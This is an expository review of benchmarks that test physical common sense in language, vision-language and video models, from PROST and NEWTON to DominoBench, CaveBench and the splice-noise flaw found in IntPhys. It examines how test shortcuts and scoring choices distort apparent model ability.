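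The best model without extra question-answering training averaged 31.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of the better scores may not reflect physical knowledge. Models averaged 36.5 percent on mass, but one of the two mass templates puts only two objects on a seesaw and offers four as answers. A model with no information about mass could get half of those questions right by choosing an object on the seesaw, and would average 37.5 percent across both templates if it guessed on the other.

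This kind of guessing shows up when the templates change the order of the objects or reverse the wording, such as by replacing "most likely to break" with "least likely". T5, another Google model, was right 52.4 percent of the time when the correct object came first in the description and 1.9 percent when it came third. The smaller RoBERTa model averaged 45 percent on breaking, but its scores on the two wordings differed by almost 90 points, so it must have got about 90 percent right with one wording and almost none with the other.

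Further training on PIQA lowered a model's PROST score, which suggests the model had learned the style of PIQA's questions more than any physics the two tests share. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that larger models and more text were unlikely to solve the problem, though the largest model they tested had only about 3 billion parameters.

*NEWTON* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tests a model's knowledge of objects' properties separately from its ability to use that knowledge. People rated more than 700 household objects on eight properties, including brittleness, stiffness and softness. The researchers used the ratings to make 160,000 questions at three levels. At the first level, a model rates an object on a three-point scale, as people did. At the second, it compares objects on a named property. At the third, it has to work out which properties matter, for example to decide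 what to put at the bottom of a backpack.

GPT-4 scored 49.7 percent on ratings, 73.9 percent on comparisons and 87.7 percent on scenarios, which seem the hardest of the three. For people's ratings, the figure was 84.4 percent, which measures how often they agreed with one another. GPT-4's ratings of stiffness scored only 8 percent, but when it had to choose an object for the bottom of the backpack, which depends on stiffness, it was right 95.7 percent of the time.

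The rating scale may explain much of this. The researchers kept only objects that people placed at one end of the scale, so a model that cautiously chose the middle option was always wrong, and they list such caution among the models' typical errors. This makes the ratings weak evidence that GPT-4 could not identify which objects are stiff. GPT-4 also did about equally well on questions with "most" and "least", unlike the models in PROST. This counts against the prediction that scaling up models would not help, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the improvement may not have come from text alone.

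### Hand-made probes

Critics of language models have often preferred to write a few prompts and publish the failures. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 continued badly. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model, and *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that it handled all the retried examples well.

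Marcus then wrote harder prompts with Ernest Davis, who had posed the egg-cracking problem to logicians. In one, a dining table is wider than the doorway it has to go through. GPT-3 suggested removing the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Tipping the table on its side would usually be enough. In another, someone absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis published examples like these in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, and wrote in the subtitle that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

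Marcus and Davis also released all 157 tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but calls these numbers "essentially meaningless". Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be difficult and left out any that a game based on GPT-3 had already answered sensibly. The answers also depended on GPT-3's settings. It gave the table saw answer when it was set to always choose the most probable continuation. With some randomness allowed, it responded to the same prompt by suggesting taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.

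The best-known success came in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described their experiments with an early, text-only version of GPT-4. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, and resting the laptop on the eggs. The bottle would go on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap, point upwards. The plan sensibly spreads the laptop's weight over all nine eggs, but nothing in it stops the eggs from rolling.

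An unusual combination of objects makes it less likely that GPT-4 had read the answer, but one good answer doesn't show how often it would succeed. Readers who see only one published example from each of two models can't tell which model is better, because the examples may have been selected. If a model solves 90 percent of such puzzles, a critic who tries 20 independent ones has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one failure to publish. If another model solves only 20 percent, an admirer who tries 20 has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one success.

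Published examples also become less useful with time, because later models may have been trained on them, along with explanations of the right answer. Developers may also correct particular failures deliberately. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raises this suspicion in its title and reports that a question about a meaningless correlation, which had drawn rambling answers, now got the same sensible reply every time.

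In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander saw this history as a pattern in which critics name tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, larger models perform them, and the critics find new ones. Marcus replied, in a passage Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Repeated improvement on new examples supports Alexander, but testing Marcus's claim requires many unpublished questions, with variants that reveal whether a model has merely learned the usual wording.

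### Text tests in 2025 and 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. PIQA-style questions are nearly saturated in widely used languages. The 2026 revision of *Global PIQA* (2025) reports that some commercial models average over 90 percent across more than 100 languages. Even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, averages 91 percent in languages with plenty of text.

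More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote Global PIQA, which covers physical common sense and other everyday knowledge. One part has 103 four-option questions, translated into 131 language varieties. The other has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 varieties. Native speakers wrote this second part directly in their own languages, and many of its questions concern local food, objects and customs.

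| Language | Translated questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 |
| Lingala | 92 | 72 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 |
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 |

*Best score by any tested model, in percent, for some of the lowest-scoring languages in Global PIQA. Guessing gives 25 on translated questions and 50 on local ones.*

The low scores on translated questions seem to come from trouble with the languages rather than ignorance of physics, since the best models answer the same questions correctly in most other languages. Ekpeye, Idoma and Urhobo, all spoken in Nigeria, were also the languages in which native speakers had to correct the machine translations most.

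Lingala and Plateau Malagasy show the opposite pattern, with models handling the language but doing worse on local questions. This looks like reporting bias, perhaps because people in a community know these things without writing about them online. The comparison is rough because the local questions vary in difficulty between languages.

People have kept their lead over models for longer on trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduces over 200 questions covering space, time, social situations and misleading wording. According to Freethink, some depend on noticing that objects will fall off a plate if nothing holds them in place. A model that treats such a question as a familiar sum about the number of objects can miss that they have fallen.

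Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in an early round of tests. Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent in 2026. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored above the human average, at 86.6 percent, according to Tabbit.

SimpleBench therefore no longer shows that people outperform the best models, but it is only weak evidence that models have overtaken them. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard error of about 3.3, more than Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9. The total score also combines physical questions with social and verbal ones, so a model could gain several points without improving at physics.

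Models are still not always consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, arranged in related groups of four. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four independent prompts all right only 89 percent of the time. The test covers much more than physics, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved reading images, so it doesn't show how reliably models answer physical questions posed in words.

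Leading models now learn from images as well as text, so high scores on text tests no longer show how much physics a model can learn from text alone.

### Formal physics

Current models are much better at formal problems than their record on simple questions suggests. Kelly and colleagues contrast failures on elementary tasks with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. A model with these abilities can easily calculate the speed of a falling cup.

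As Moravec's paradox would suggest, the contrast shows that skill with equations doesn't guarantee everyday judgement. A formal problem, like the school exercise about the cup, comes with its quantities already chosen. A computer can also often check the answer, which makes it easy to train a model on many such problems.

These models have some knowledge of everyday physics, since they answer most text questions about it correctly. Comparisons with their mathematical ability usually set their best results in mathematics against their worst mistakes elsewhere, leaving out failed attempts at proofs and correct answers to everyday questions. A fair comparison would use success rates on comparable samples of both kinds of problem.

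Everyday text questions test only part of physical common sense, because the writer has already put the scene into words and usually mentions the objects that matter. The same is true when researchers describe a physical layout in writing, as in the text-only mode of DominoBench, a test of prediction. With a picture or video, the model has to find those objects itself before it can work out what they will do.

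## Can models that describe a scene predict what will happen in it?

Vision-language models describe pictures fluently. Given a photograph of a cup near the edge of a table, a current model will name the objects and mention that the cup might fall. Critics say that these models describe scenes better than they understand the physics, so a good description doesn't show that a model can predict what happens next. To test this, researchers have to ask for both a description and a prediction, without hinting at the correct prediction in the wording.

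*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports an early comparison of description and prediction, using 100 of the photographs of wooden towers that Lerer and colleagues had taken to test PhysNet. Models named the background colour almost perfectly, and the two strongest, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, could also list the colours of the blocks from top to bottom. But when asked whether each tower was stable, GPT-4V did only slightly better than chance, and Claude 3's small lead over chance was not statistically significant.

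People also found these scenes much easier to describe than to predict. They can easily name the colours, but their predictions for the same towers were only 65.6 percent accurate on average. For the models, description was not always easier. In another task, GPT-4V came close to human accuracy at predicting how many blocks would fall if someone removed one, but even the model that was best at counting the blocks was off by more than one on average.

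In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), Schulze Buschoff and other researchers gave models extra training on intuitive physics. The models improved at the tasks they were trained on, but the gains did not carry over reliably to pictures that looked different.

### Two videos and one question

Questions about videos are especially open to shortcuts. PhysBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers objects' properties, their relations, whole scenes and how things move. Its wording lets models answer questions without the videos, according to *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Other questions need only one frame. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists ways to detect this, such as giving a model only the text, only one frame, or shuffled frames. If the score hardly drops, the questions don't test whether the model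 followed the motion.

MVPBench, which Benno Krojer and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, blocks such shortcuts with minimal pairs of videos that share a question, according to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. For example, a cup might slide to a stop just short of a table's edge in one video and go over the edge in the other. The question for both would be whether the cup stays on the table.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes scoring in which a model earns credit only if it gets both videos in a pair right. A model that ignores the videos and always gives the same answer would get half the questions right but none of the pairs, while random guessing would get 25 percent of the pairs. Cues that the two videos share, including the wording, the setting and the kind of object, therefore give a model no advantage, but cues that differ between them, such as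 lighting, still can.

MVPBench has 55,000 questions about real and simulated footage. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model at the time scored 40.2 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for people.

### Pouring water into another glass

Piaget also studied conservation, the understanding that a quantity can stay the same when its appearance changes. For example, water stands higher when poured into a narrower glass, but the amount is the same. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, turned his tests into 192 videos of liquid, coins, straws and playdough. They paired each video with another that had the same setup but in which the quantity changed. For each video, a model had to choose between "the same" and two other answers, each with one quantity as greater.

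The 112 models' average scores ranged from about 20 to 69 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent, and six people averaged 98 percent. When Luo and colleagues gave credit only if a model got both videos in a pair right, 82 models scored under 10 percent. The researchers compare this with a chance level of 33.3 percent, which is too high for pairs. Someone guessing among three answers would get both right one time in nine, or about 11 percent, so most models did only slightly worse than guessing.

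The models did so badly because they tended to answer "the same" whatever happened. This came largely from the wording of the question. When the researchers replaced the frames with blank white pictures, the models still answered "the same" more than 70 percent of the time. With the real frames, they gave that answer only about 60 percent of the time on the videos where it was correct, so seeing the frames made them less accurate on those videos. Adding more frames did not reliably help.

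Luo and colleagues also examined the internal workings of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it wrongly answered "the same", it was more confident than when it correctly noticed a change, and it gave more weight to the first frame. It may have judged the quantity at the start and not updated that judgement. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Vision got more than a third of the pairs right. All three date from 2025, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for current models.

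### Explaining an event and predicting one

PhysVista, which Peng and colleagues released in October 2026, covers several kinds of physical question about real and AI-generated videos. In the prediction task, a model sees the beginning of a video and chooses the ending. In another task, it has to name every physical principle that an impossible event violates. The F1 score for that task falls if the model misses a violated principle or names one that the video does not violate.

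| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe where things are | 85.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
| Choose the mechanism behind an event | 56.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Choose a change that would make an event possible | 71.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| Name every violated principle (F1) | 33.2 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 51.6 |
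| Predict the ending | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| Say what would have happened otherwise | 33.6 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 49.6 |

*Scores in percent, from Peng and colleagues.*

These results support the critics. Both newer models are good at choosing an explanation or a repair, but get only about half of the predictions and counterfactuals right. But part of the difference may come from the answer options, because two options in the prediction task may differ only in whether an object stops just before a mark or exactly at it. The low scores for naming violated principles show that the difficulty isn't limited to predicting the future, since the model has already seen everything that happens in that task.

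### A ball, a seesaw and a counterweight

The most detailed test of prediction is *DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026), which asked 30 models about still pictures of chain reactions, drawn from the side on a grid. In each picture, a person labelled A is about to push a ball. The push sets off three to five mechanisms, such as rows of dominoes, pits, pendulums and seesaws, with other people standing or lying in the way. The question is always who dies, and under the rules a person dies if any moving solid object touches them.

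A physics simulator supplies the right answers. The full benchmark has 854 pictures in 427 minimal pairs. The two pictures in a pair differ in one measurement, by one to three small grid steps, which is enough to reverse the fate of one person, whom Ferrara calls the deciding person. To make sure the answers were robust, Ferrara rejected any scene in which someone's fate changed when friction in the simulator was 10 percent stronger or weaker.

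In one pair of pictures, the chain reaction ends when a small wooden ball drops into a bucket on the left arm of a seesaw. Spikes hang from that arm over a person, C, lying on the ground. A stone counterweight on the right arm holds the spikes up. The counterweight is 1.25 squares wide in the first picture and 1.5 in the second.

To predict what happens to C, a solver has to compare turning effects, calculated as mass times distance from the pivot. The ball has a radius of 0.5 and wood has a density of 0.6, so the ball's mass is 0.6 × π × 0.5² = 0.47. It lands 4.35 squares from the pivot, so its turning effect is 0.47 × 4.35, or about 2.05. In the first picture, a turning effect of about 1.85 holds up the empty seesaw's left arm. The ball's turning effect is larger, so the arm comes down and the spikes hit C.

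The counterweight in the second picture is a quarter of a square wider. It is half a square tall and made of stone with a density of 2.5, so the extra mass is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.31. If the block is flush with the end of the arm, which is three squares long, the added stone sits about 1.6 squares from the pivot and adds about 0.5 to the torque. The resisting torque is now roughly 2.4, which the ball is too light to overcome, so C survives.

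Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction for each picture, but it wrongly predicted that C would survive in the first and die in the second.

### What each hint adds

Ferrara posed the questions with four levels of help, each time in a fresh conversation:

1. The model gets no hint, though its instructions already tell it to work through the chain and check any quantity that could matter.
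2. It gets a general reminder to consider the quantitative details.
3. It also gets a pointer to the deciding step, such as whether the ball in the bucket can outweigh the counterweight.
4. It also gets the calculation in words, with the numbers it needs but not the result.

With the fourth hint, Opus 5.5 got both seesaw pictures right. The table gives results for the whole benchmark. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair scores 50 percent on the deciding person. To get a pair right, a model must correctly predict what happens to everyone in both pictures.

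| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, with calculation | Pairs right, no hint | Pairs right, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53 | 78 | 5 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 54 | 4 | 8 |

*Selected results in percent, from Ferrara. Anyone can download the last two models.*

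More models answered questions about a subset of 124 pictures. With the calculation, nearly all the closed models, which can't be downloaded, got the deciding person right 80 to 92 percent of the time.

The weaker hints helped much less. On the subset, Opus 5.5 scored 59 percent with no hint, 60 with the reminder, 65 with the pointer and 91 with the calculation. The pointer helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 more, raising its score from 58 to 73 percent. In the full benchmark, the four Claude models that answered every question gave the same answer to both pictures in 50 to 69 percent of pairs. They seem to have predicted the typical outcome of such a chain reaction without accounting for the one measurement that had crossed a threshold.

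The same four models were overconfident. Without hints, they gave the deciding person at least an 80 percent chance of either dying or surviving in 63 to 76 percent of the pictures. If those probabilities had been accurate, these confident predictions would have been right at least 80 percent of the time, but they were right 59 to 63 percent of the time. With the calculation, the accuracy of confident predictions rose to between 83 and 90 percent.

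### How hard the pictures are

Ferrara did not test people, so DominoBench can't show that models predict worse than humans do. People might also find these pictures hard. In the seesaw example, the ball's turning effect exceeds the seesaw's by only about 11 percent, which few people could see at a glance. If people judge scenes by running a few noisy mental simulations, as Battaglia and colleagues propose, they would often get such close cases wrong. The benchmark therefore tests careful calculation at least as much as intuitive physics. But the models usually gave a confident answer, whereas a person who couldn't tell which way the seesaw would tip would probably admit it.

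A still picture also can't show how fast anything will be moving. In many cases a solver can work this out. The first ball in the seesaw scene starts at 1.5 squares per second and rolls down a slope 2.25 squares high. For a solid disc that rolls without slipping,

v² = v₀² + (4/3)gh

where v₀ is the starting speed and h is the height of the slope. With g at 9.81, the ball reaches the bottom at about 5.6 squares per second. After several collisions and landings, though, such estimates become much less certain. The fourth hint supplies speeds measured in the simulation, along with quantities such as the 1.85 for the empty seesaw, which depends on the plank, bucket and spikes as well as the counterweight.

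The models also had to work without tools. A model that could write and run code might simulate the scene, and systems such as PhysMind have shown that a simulator can help a vision-language model a great deal. Comparisons between companies' models are rough, because Ferrara ran OpenAI's models at high reasoning effort but Claude at its default settings. Results also vary between runs. When Opus 5.5 answered the 124 pictures a second time without hints, its score on the deciding person rose from 59 to 67 percent.

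### Seeing, choosing the quantity and calculating

A model can make a wrong prediction because it misreads the picture, overlooks the quantity that matters or gets its value wrong, or calculates incorrectly. To test the first explanation, Ferrara replaced the pictures with exact coordinates in text. The three Claude 5.5 models scored 57 to 59 percent from the pictures and 60 to 64 percent from the text, so misreading the pictures explains few of their mistakes on these drawings. Strong models usually reach the right answer once they have the method and the numbers, so calculation is not their main obstacle either.

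That leaves the steps in between. Because the fourth hint gives both the method and the numbers, DominoBench doesn't show whether models fail to find the right calculation or find it but use the wrong values.

*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 410 questions about real videos to test whether a model can combine what it observes with facts it can look up. To estimate the kinetic energy of a moving hand, for example, a model needs the hand's speed from the video and a typical mass for a hand, which it puts into the formula ½mv². For a hand of 0.4 kilograms moving at 3 metres per second, the answer is 1.8 joules. If the model misjudges the speed as 4 metres per second, the same formula gives 3.2 joules.

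Although the six models could search the web and run Python code, the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged only 50 percent, even with partial credit. The models usually used the right physics but applied it to the wrong inputs. Another AI model rated each part of Gemini's solutions from 0 to 1. On the two halves of the benchmark, Gemini averaged 0.90 and 0.93 for choosing a suitable formula, 0.63 and 0.75 for working through the numbers, and only 0.49 and 0.59 for identifying the right quantities and where they came from.

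The conservation results suggest that seeing matters more in videos, where a model has to track changes between frames. But seeing doesn't fully explain the results even there, because 12 models still gave lopsided answers when Luo and colleagues gave them detailed written descriptions of the videos. The models still favoured "the same" on questions about number and length, but on volume and size they now tended to answer that the quantity had changed.

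Which step fails also depends on the mechanism. In one DominoBench mechanism, a ball with a notch in it rolls over a person's head, and the person survives only if the notch faces down when the ball reaches them. The notch starts at the top, so the solver has to divide the length of the path by the ball's circumference. A ball of radius 1 that rolls 15.7 squares makes two and a half turns, which leaves the notch at the bottom. Without hints, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly predicted whether the person survives in 93 percent of these pictures, and Opus 5.5 did so in 57 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol can evidently recognize that it needs the number of turns and calculate it.

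The same model scored 52 percent on dominoes, no better than guessing, although the basic rule is simpler. A domino knocks over the next one only if the gap between them is shorter than the domino is tall. Even when the hint gave the calculation, GPT-6.1 Sol reached only 60 percent, while Sonnet 5.5 reached 95 percent. On jumps, the hint lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 91 to 74 percent, apparently because the model's own method worked better than the hint's, which requires different steps depending on whether the ball clears a wall. This drop helps explain why the hints raised its overall score so little.

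### Working back to hidden causes

The best evidence that some current models can reason well about physical scenes comes from *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, November 2026). *CaveBench* uses 20 simulated pieces of apparatus, covering motion, heat, electromagnetism, sound and light. A model receives a description of the apparatus and seven pictures of its interior, one from the start and one after each of six actions by someone outside. It must work out what each action was. In one setup, it has to identify which layer of a liquid the person heated or cooled.

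The apparatus does not reset between events, so the model also has to distinguish new effects from old ones. An answer counts as correct only if all six events are right. GPT-6.1 Sol got 68 percent of the 200 sequences right, and a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, got 65 percent. No other model scored above 28.5 percent.

GPT-6.1 Sol was right 83.7 percent of the time on questions with only one event. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get six events in a row right about 34 percent of the time (0.837⁶). Its actual score was twice that, so its mistakes must cluster. It probably handles most of the setups well enough to get every event right and handles a few poorly. In a separate comparison, more reasoning effort raised its overall score from 59.5 to 74 percent. Its score rose from 40 to 100 percent on a setup with pendulums but fell from 70 to 50 percent on one that shows stress in a material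 through coloured patterns.

The mistakes of weaker models again show that a model can give the correct physical law and still misapply it. In one setup, two metal leaves move closer together when someone inserts a slab of insulating material. Qwen3.5-9B's answer described this effect correctly but took leaves that were still partly open as a sign that the slab was fully in, when it was only halfway in.

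CaveBench asks models to infer causes from effects, so it doesn't test prediction. Its descriptions also explain how each apparatus works. In DominoBench, by contrast, the model must identify which quantity matters and work out its value before anything has moved.

### How fast the gap is closing

Models can already predict well in simple scenes. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 86 percent of CLEVRER's predictive questions about sliding and colliding objects. On harder tests, progress is quick but uneven. On DominoBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 13 percent of pairs right without hints, and its GPT-6.1 Sol got 40 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 16 percent, the same as the much older Claude Opus 4.1. On the 124-picture subset, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 24 percent of pairs right, compared with 13 percent for Opus 5.5.

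In CaveBench, Lin and colleagues call GPT-6.1 a substantial advance, but they compare its Sol and Terra versions with the Luna version of GPT-6. Gains within a single product line are smaller. Luna rose from 19.5 percent in GPT-5.6 to 28.5 percent in GPT-6, and Claude Sonnet rose from 3 percent in version 5 to 16.5 percent in version 5.5.

A model can improve at one kind of prediction without improving at another. In PhysVista, GPT-6 Sol was far better than GPT-5.2 at ordering frames and explaining events but no better at predicting endings, while Claude Opus gained about 10 points on prediction between versions 4.6 and 5.5. DominoBench provides the rules and a scale drawing on a grid, so a model can gain a lot there by getting better at calculation. Better calculation helps less with filmed events, which have no grid or list of densities, because the model has to estimate those values by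 eye.

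## Does surprise at an impossible video show knowledge of physics?

Researchers can check a vision-language model's predictions directly by asking it questions. V-JEPA and similar networks can't answer questions, so most of the evidence that they have learned physics comes from surprise scores. But an impossible video may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics, and in 2026 several groups found such reasons in the standard tests.

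### A change of noise in IntPhys

V-JEPA's best score was 98 percent on IntPhys, whose designers made impossible films by joining parts of possible ones. For example, to make one object become two behind a screen, they joined the beginning of a film with one object to the end of a film with two.

The join can reveal that a film is impossible. According to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, each film has its own faint rendering noise, which changes pixel brightness by one or two levels on a scale of 255. In an impossible film, the noise changes at the join between the two original films. If a screen hides the objects at that moment, the change comes seconds before the screen drops and reveals the wrong number of objects. When the Meta researchers ran their own video model on such a film, its error jumped at the join and not when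 the screen dropped.

To test how well the noise alone identifies the impossible film, they wrote a program that ignores objects and motion. It finds the first frame at which the two films in a pair differ, measures how much the still background changes at that frame in each film, and labels the film with the larger change impossible. The program was right on 99.8 percent of 6,480 pairs. In the other 12 pairs, the films are identical or differ only in the last four frames.

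The researchers then rebuilt the benchmark as IntPhys v1.1. They replaced each pixel in an impossible film with the same pixel from its possible partner if the two were within three brightness levels of each other. For example, if a patch of wall has a brightness of 121 in the possible film and 119 in the impossible one, it becomes 121 in both. A missing dark cube changes the brightness by much more than three levels, so that difference stays. The noise now continues unbroken across the join, and only the objects differ.

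| Model | Original IntPhys | v1.1 | v1.1: object permanence | v1.1: constant shape | v1.1: continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (large) | 70.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 51.8 | 64.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 (huge) | 87.3 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 52.6 | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 (giant) | 64.3 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 53.9 | 73.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (gigantic) | 92.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 73.6 |
| JEP-AV (base) | 95.5 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
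| JEP-AV (large) | 98.4 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 83.9 |
| AVJ-WM (base) | 96.4 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 75.2 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 81.6 |
| AV-CDiT | not given | 68.6 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 62.9 |

*Percentage of pairs in which the impossible video caused more surprise. Guessing gives 50. AVJ-WM and AV-CDiT are world models that predict JEP-AV's encodings of what comes next; AV-CDiT does so by diffusion.*

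The researchers conclude that scores on the original IntPhys, including their own near-perfect ones, largely measure sensitivity to the splice. The best models' results are consistent with this. The larger JEP-AV's lead over guessing fell from 48 points on the original to 19 on v1.1, and V-JEPA 2.1's fell from 42 to 15. The giant version of V-JEPA 2 does not fit the conclusion, because it scored the same on both versions. Every retested model still did better than chance on v1.1, since guessing on this many pairs would usually score within 1.2 points of 50 percent. The original V-JEPA may also do better than chance, but the researchers did not retest it.

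### Mirror images and reversed films

Most of these models did best on continuity, where an object in the impossible video jumps from one place to another. Such a jump violates physics, but objects also almost never move that way in ordinary videos. A network could therefore show surprise at the jump even if it had learned only how patches of a picture usually shift between frames.

*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) separated these explanations by flipping whole videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turning them upside down or playing them backwards. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion. A possible event stays possible when flipped left to right, but turning it upside down can make it impossible, because a falling ball then moves upwards. Playing a video backwards also makes the event impossible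 if gravity or momentum gives it a direction, as when scattered blocks rise to form a tower.

On GRASP, V-JEPA showed surprise at videos shown upside down or played backwards but not at mirror images, as expected of a model that knows physics. On IntPhys, it showed surprise only at the mirror images.

The GRASP result is some evidence that V-JEPA has learned about gravity and inertia, but turning a video upside down also puts the floor at the top and reverses the direction of the lighting. Playing the video backwards is a better control because each frame still looks normal. However, a ball rolling past at a steady speed looks equally possible in both directions, so not every backwards video should produce surprise. Knowledge of gravity and inertia can't explain why mirror images produced surprise, especially since the training settings that Garrido and colleagues list for V-JEPA include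 left-right flips.

### Where the error occurs

A surprise score usually averages the error over the whole picture, although a violation may affect only a small part of it. Xu and Cai measured V-JEPA's error only where and when the violation is visible. For each pair of videos, they found the first frame in which the relevant object differs between the two, and marked the patches where it differs from that frame on. They subtracted one video's error from the other's as usual, but only for the marked patches.

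Averaging surprise over the whole picture can reverse the result at the violation. V-JEPA divides each picture into 196 patches. Suppose the violation covers ten of them, and the error there is 0.07 higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. If the impossible video's error is 0.02 lower on the other 186 patches, the difference in average surprise is (10 × 0.07 − 186 × 0.02) / 196, or about −0.015, and the model gets the pair wrong even though its surprise was higher where the violation occurred.

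Xu and Cai compared the two measures on 150 pairs from the test set made for PLATO, using a small V-JEPA that they were training on video from cameras worn by young children. The model was right by only one measure on 43 pairs (28.7 percent), 24 by the local measure and 19 by the whole-video measure.

The disagreement is less striking than it sounds because the model had completed only about an eighth of its training. It was right on 44 percent of pairs by the whole-video measure and 47 percent by the local one, so neither measure showed any sign of understanding. By the end of training, the two measures gave the same verdict on about 89 percent of pairs.

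Another V-JEPA, which other researchers had trained on a different set of children's recordings, gives better reason for concern. It scored about 80 percent on continuity over the whole video but only 54 percent where the violation occurred, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. For the original V-JEPA, measuring only where the violation occurred raised the continuity score from about 68 to 73 percent.

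Measuring error locally would also reduce the influence of the noise in IntPhys, which changes across the background and often well before the visible violation. But even local error isn't always a sign of physical knowledge. In one IntPhys pair, three of four models had higher error on the *possible* video in the patches that Xu and Cai had marked. They suspect this happened because an object was moving there in the possible video but was absent from the impossible one, and motion is harder to predict than an empty background.

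### A ball that stops and a ball that falls

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes a test designed to distinguish physically impossible events from those that are just hard to predict. The researchers simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stops at the height of the platform or continues downwards. Stopping is possible when the platform is there but impossible over the opening. The researchers gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames and measured its prediction error on the rest.

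| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

*Average results for V-JEPA 2 over 256 versions of the scene.*

V-JEPA 2 had more error when the ball stopped than when it kept moving, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Testing only the opening would suggest that the network had learned that unsupported objects fall, while testing only the platform would suggest it had learned that objects pass through solid surfaces. A simpler explanation for both results is that the network predicts continued motion better than a stop.

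Other changes affected the error without making an event impossible. On videos from Physion++, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the average error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, while repeating a single frame, so that nothing moved, raised it. The colour result is easier to interpret, because a frozen clip can look physically wrong if it shows an object stopped in midair. In these Physion++ tests, the encoder also processed the whole clip before the predictor made its prediction, so the task differed from forecasting an unseen future.

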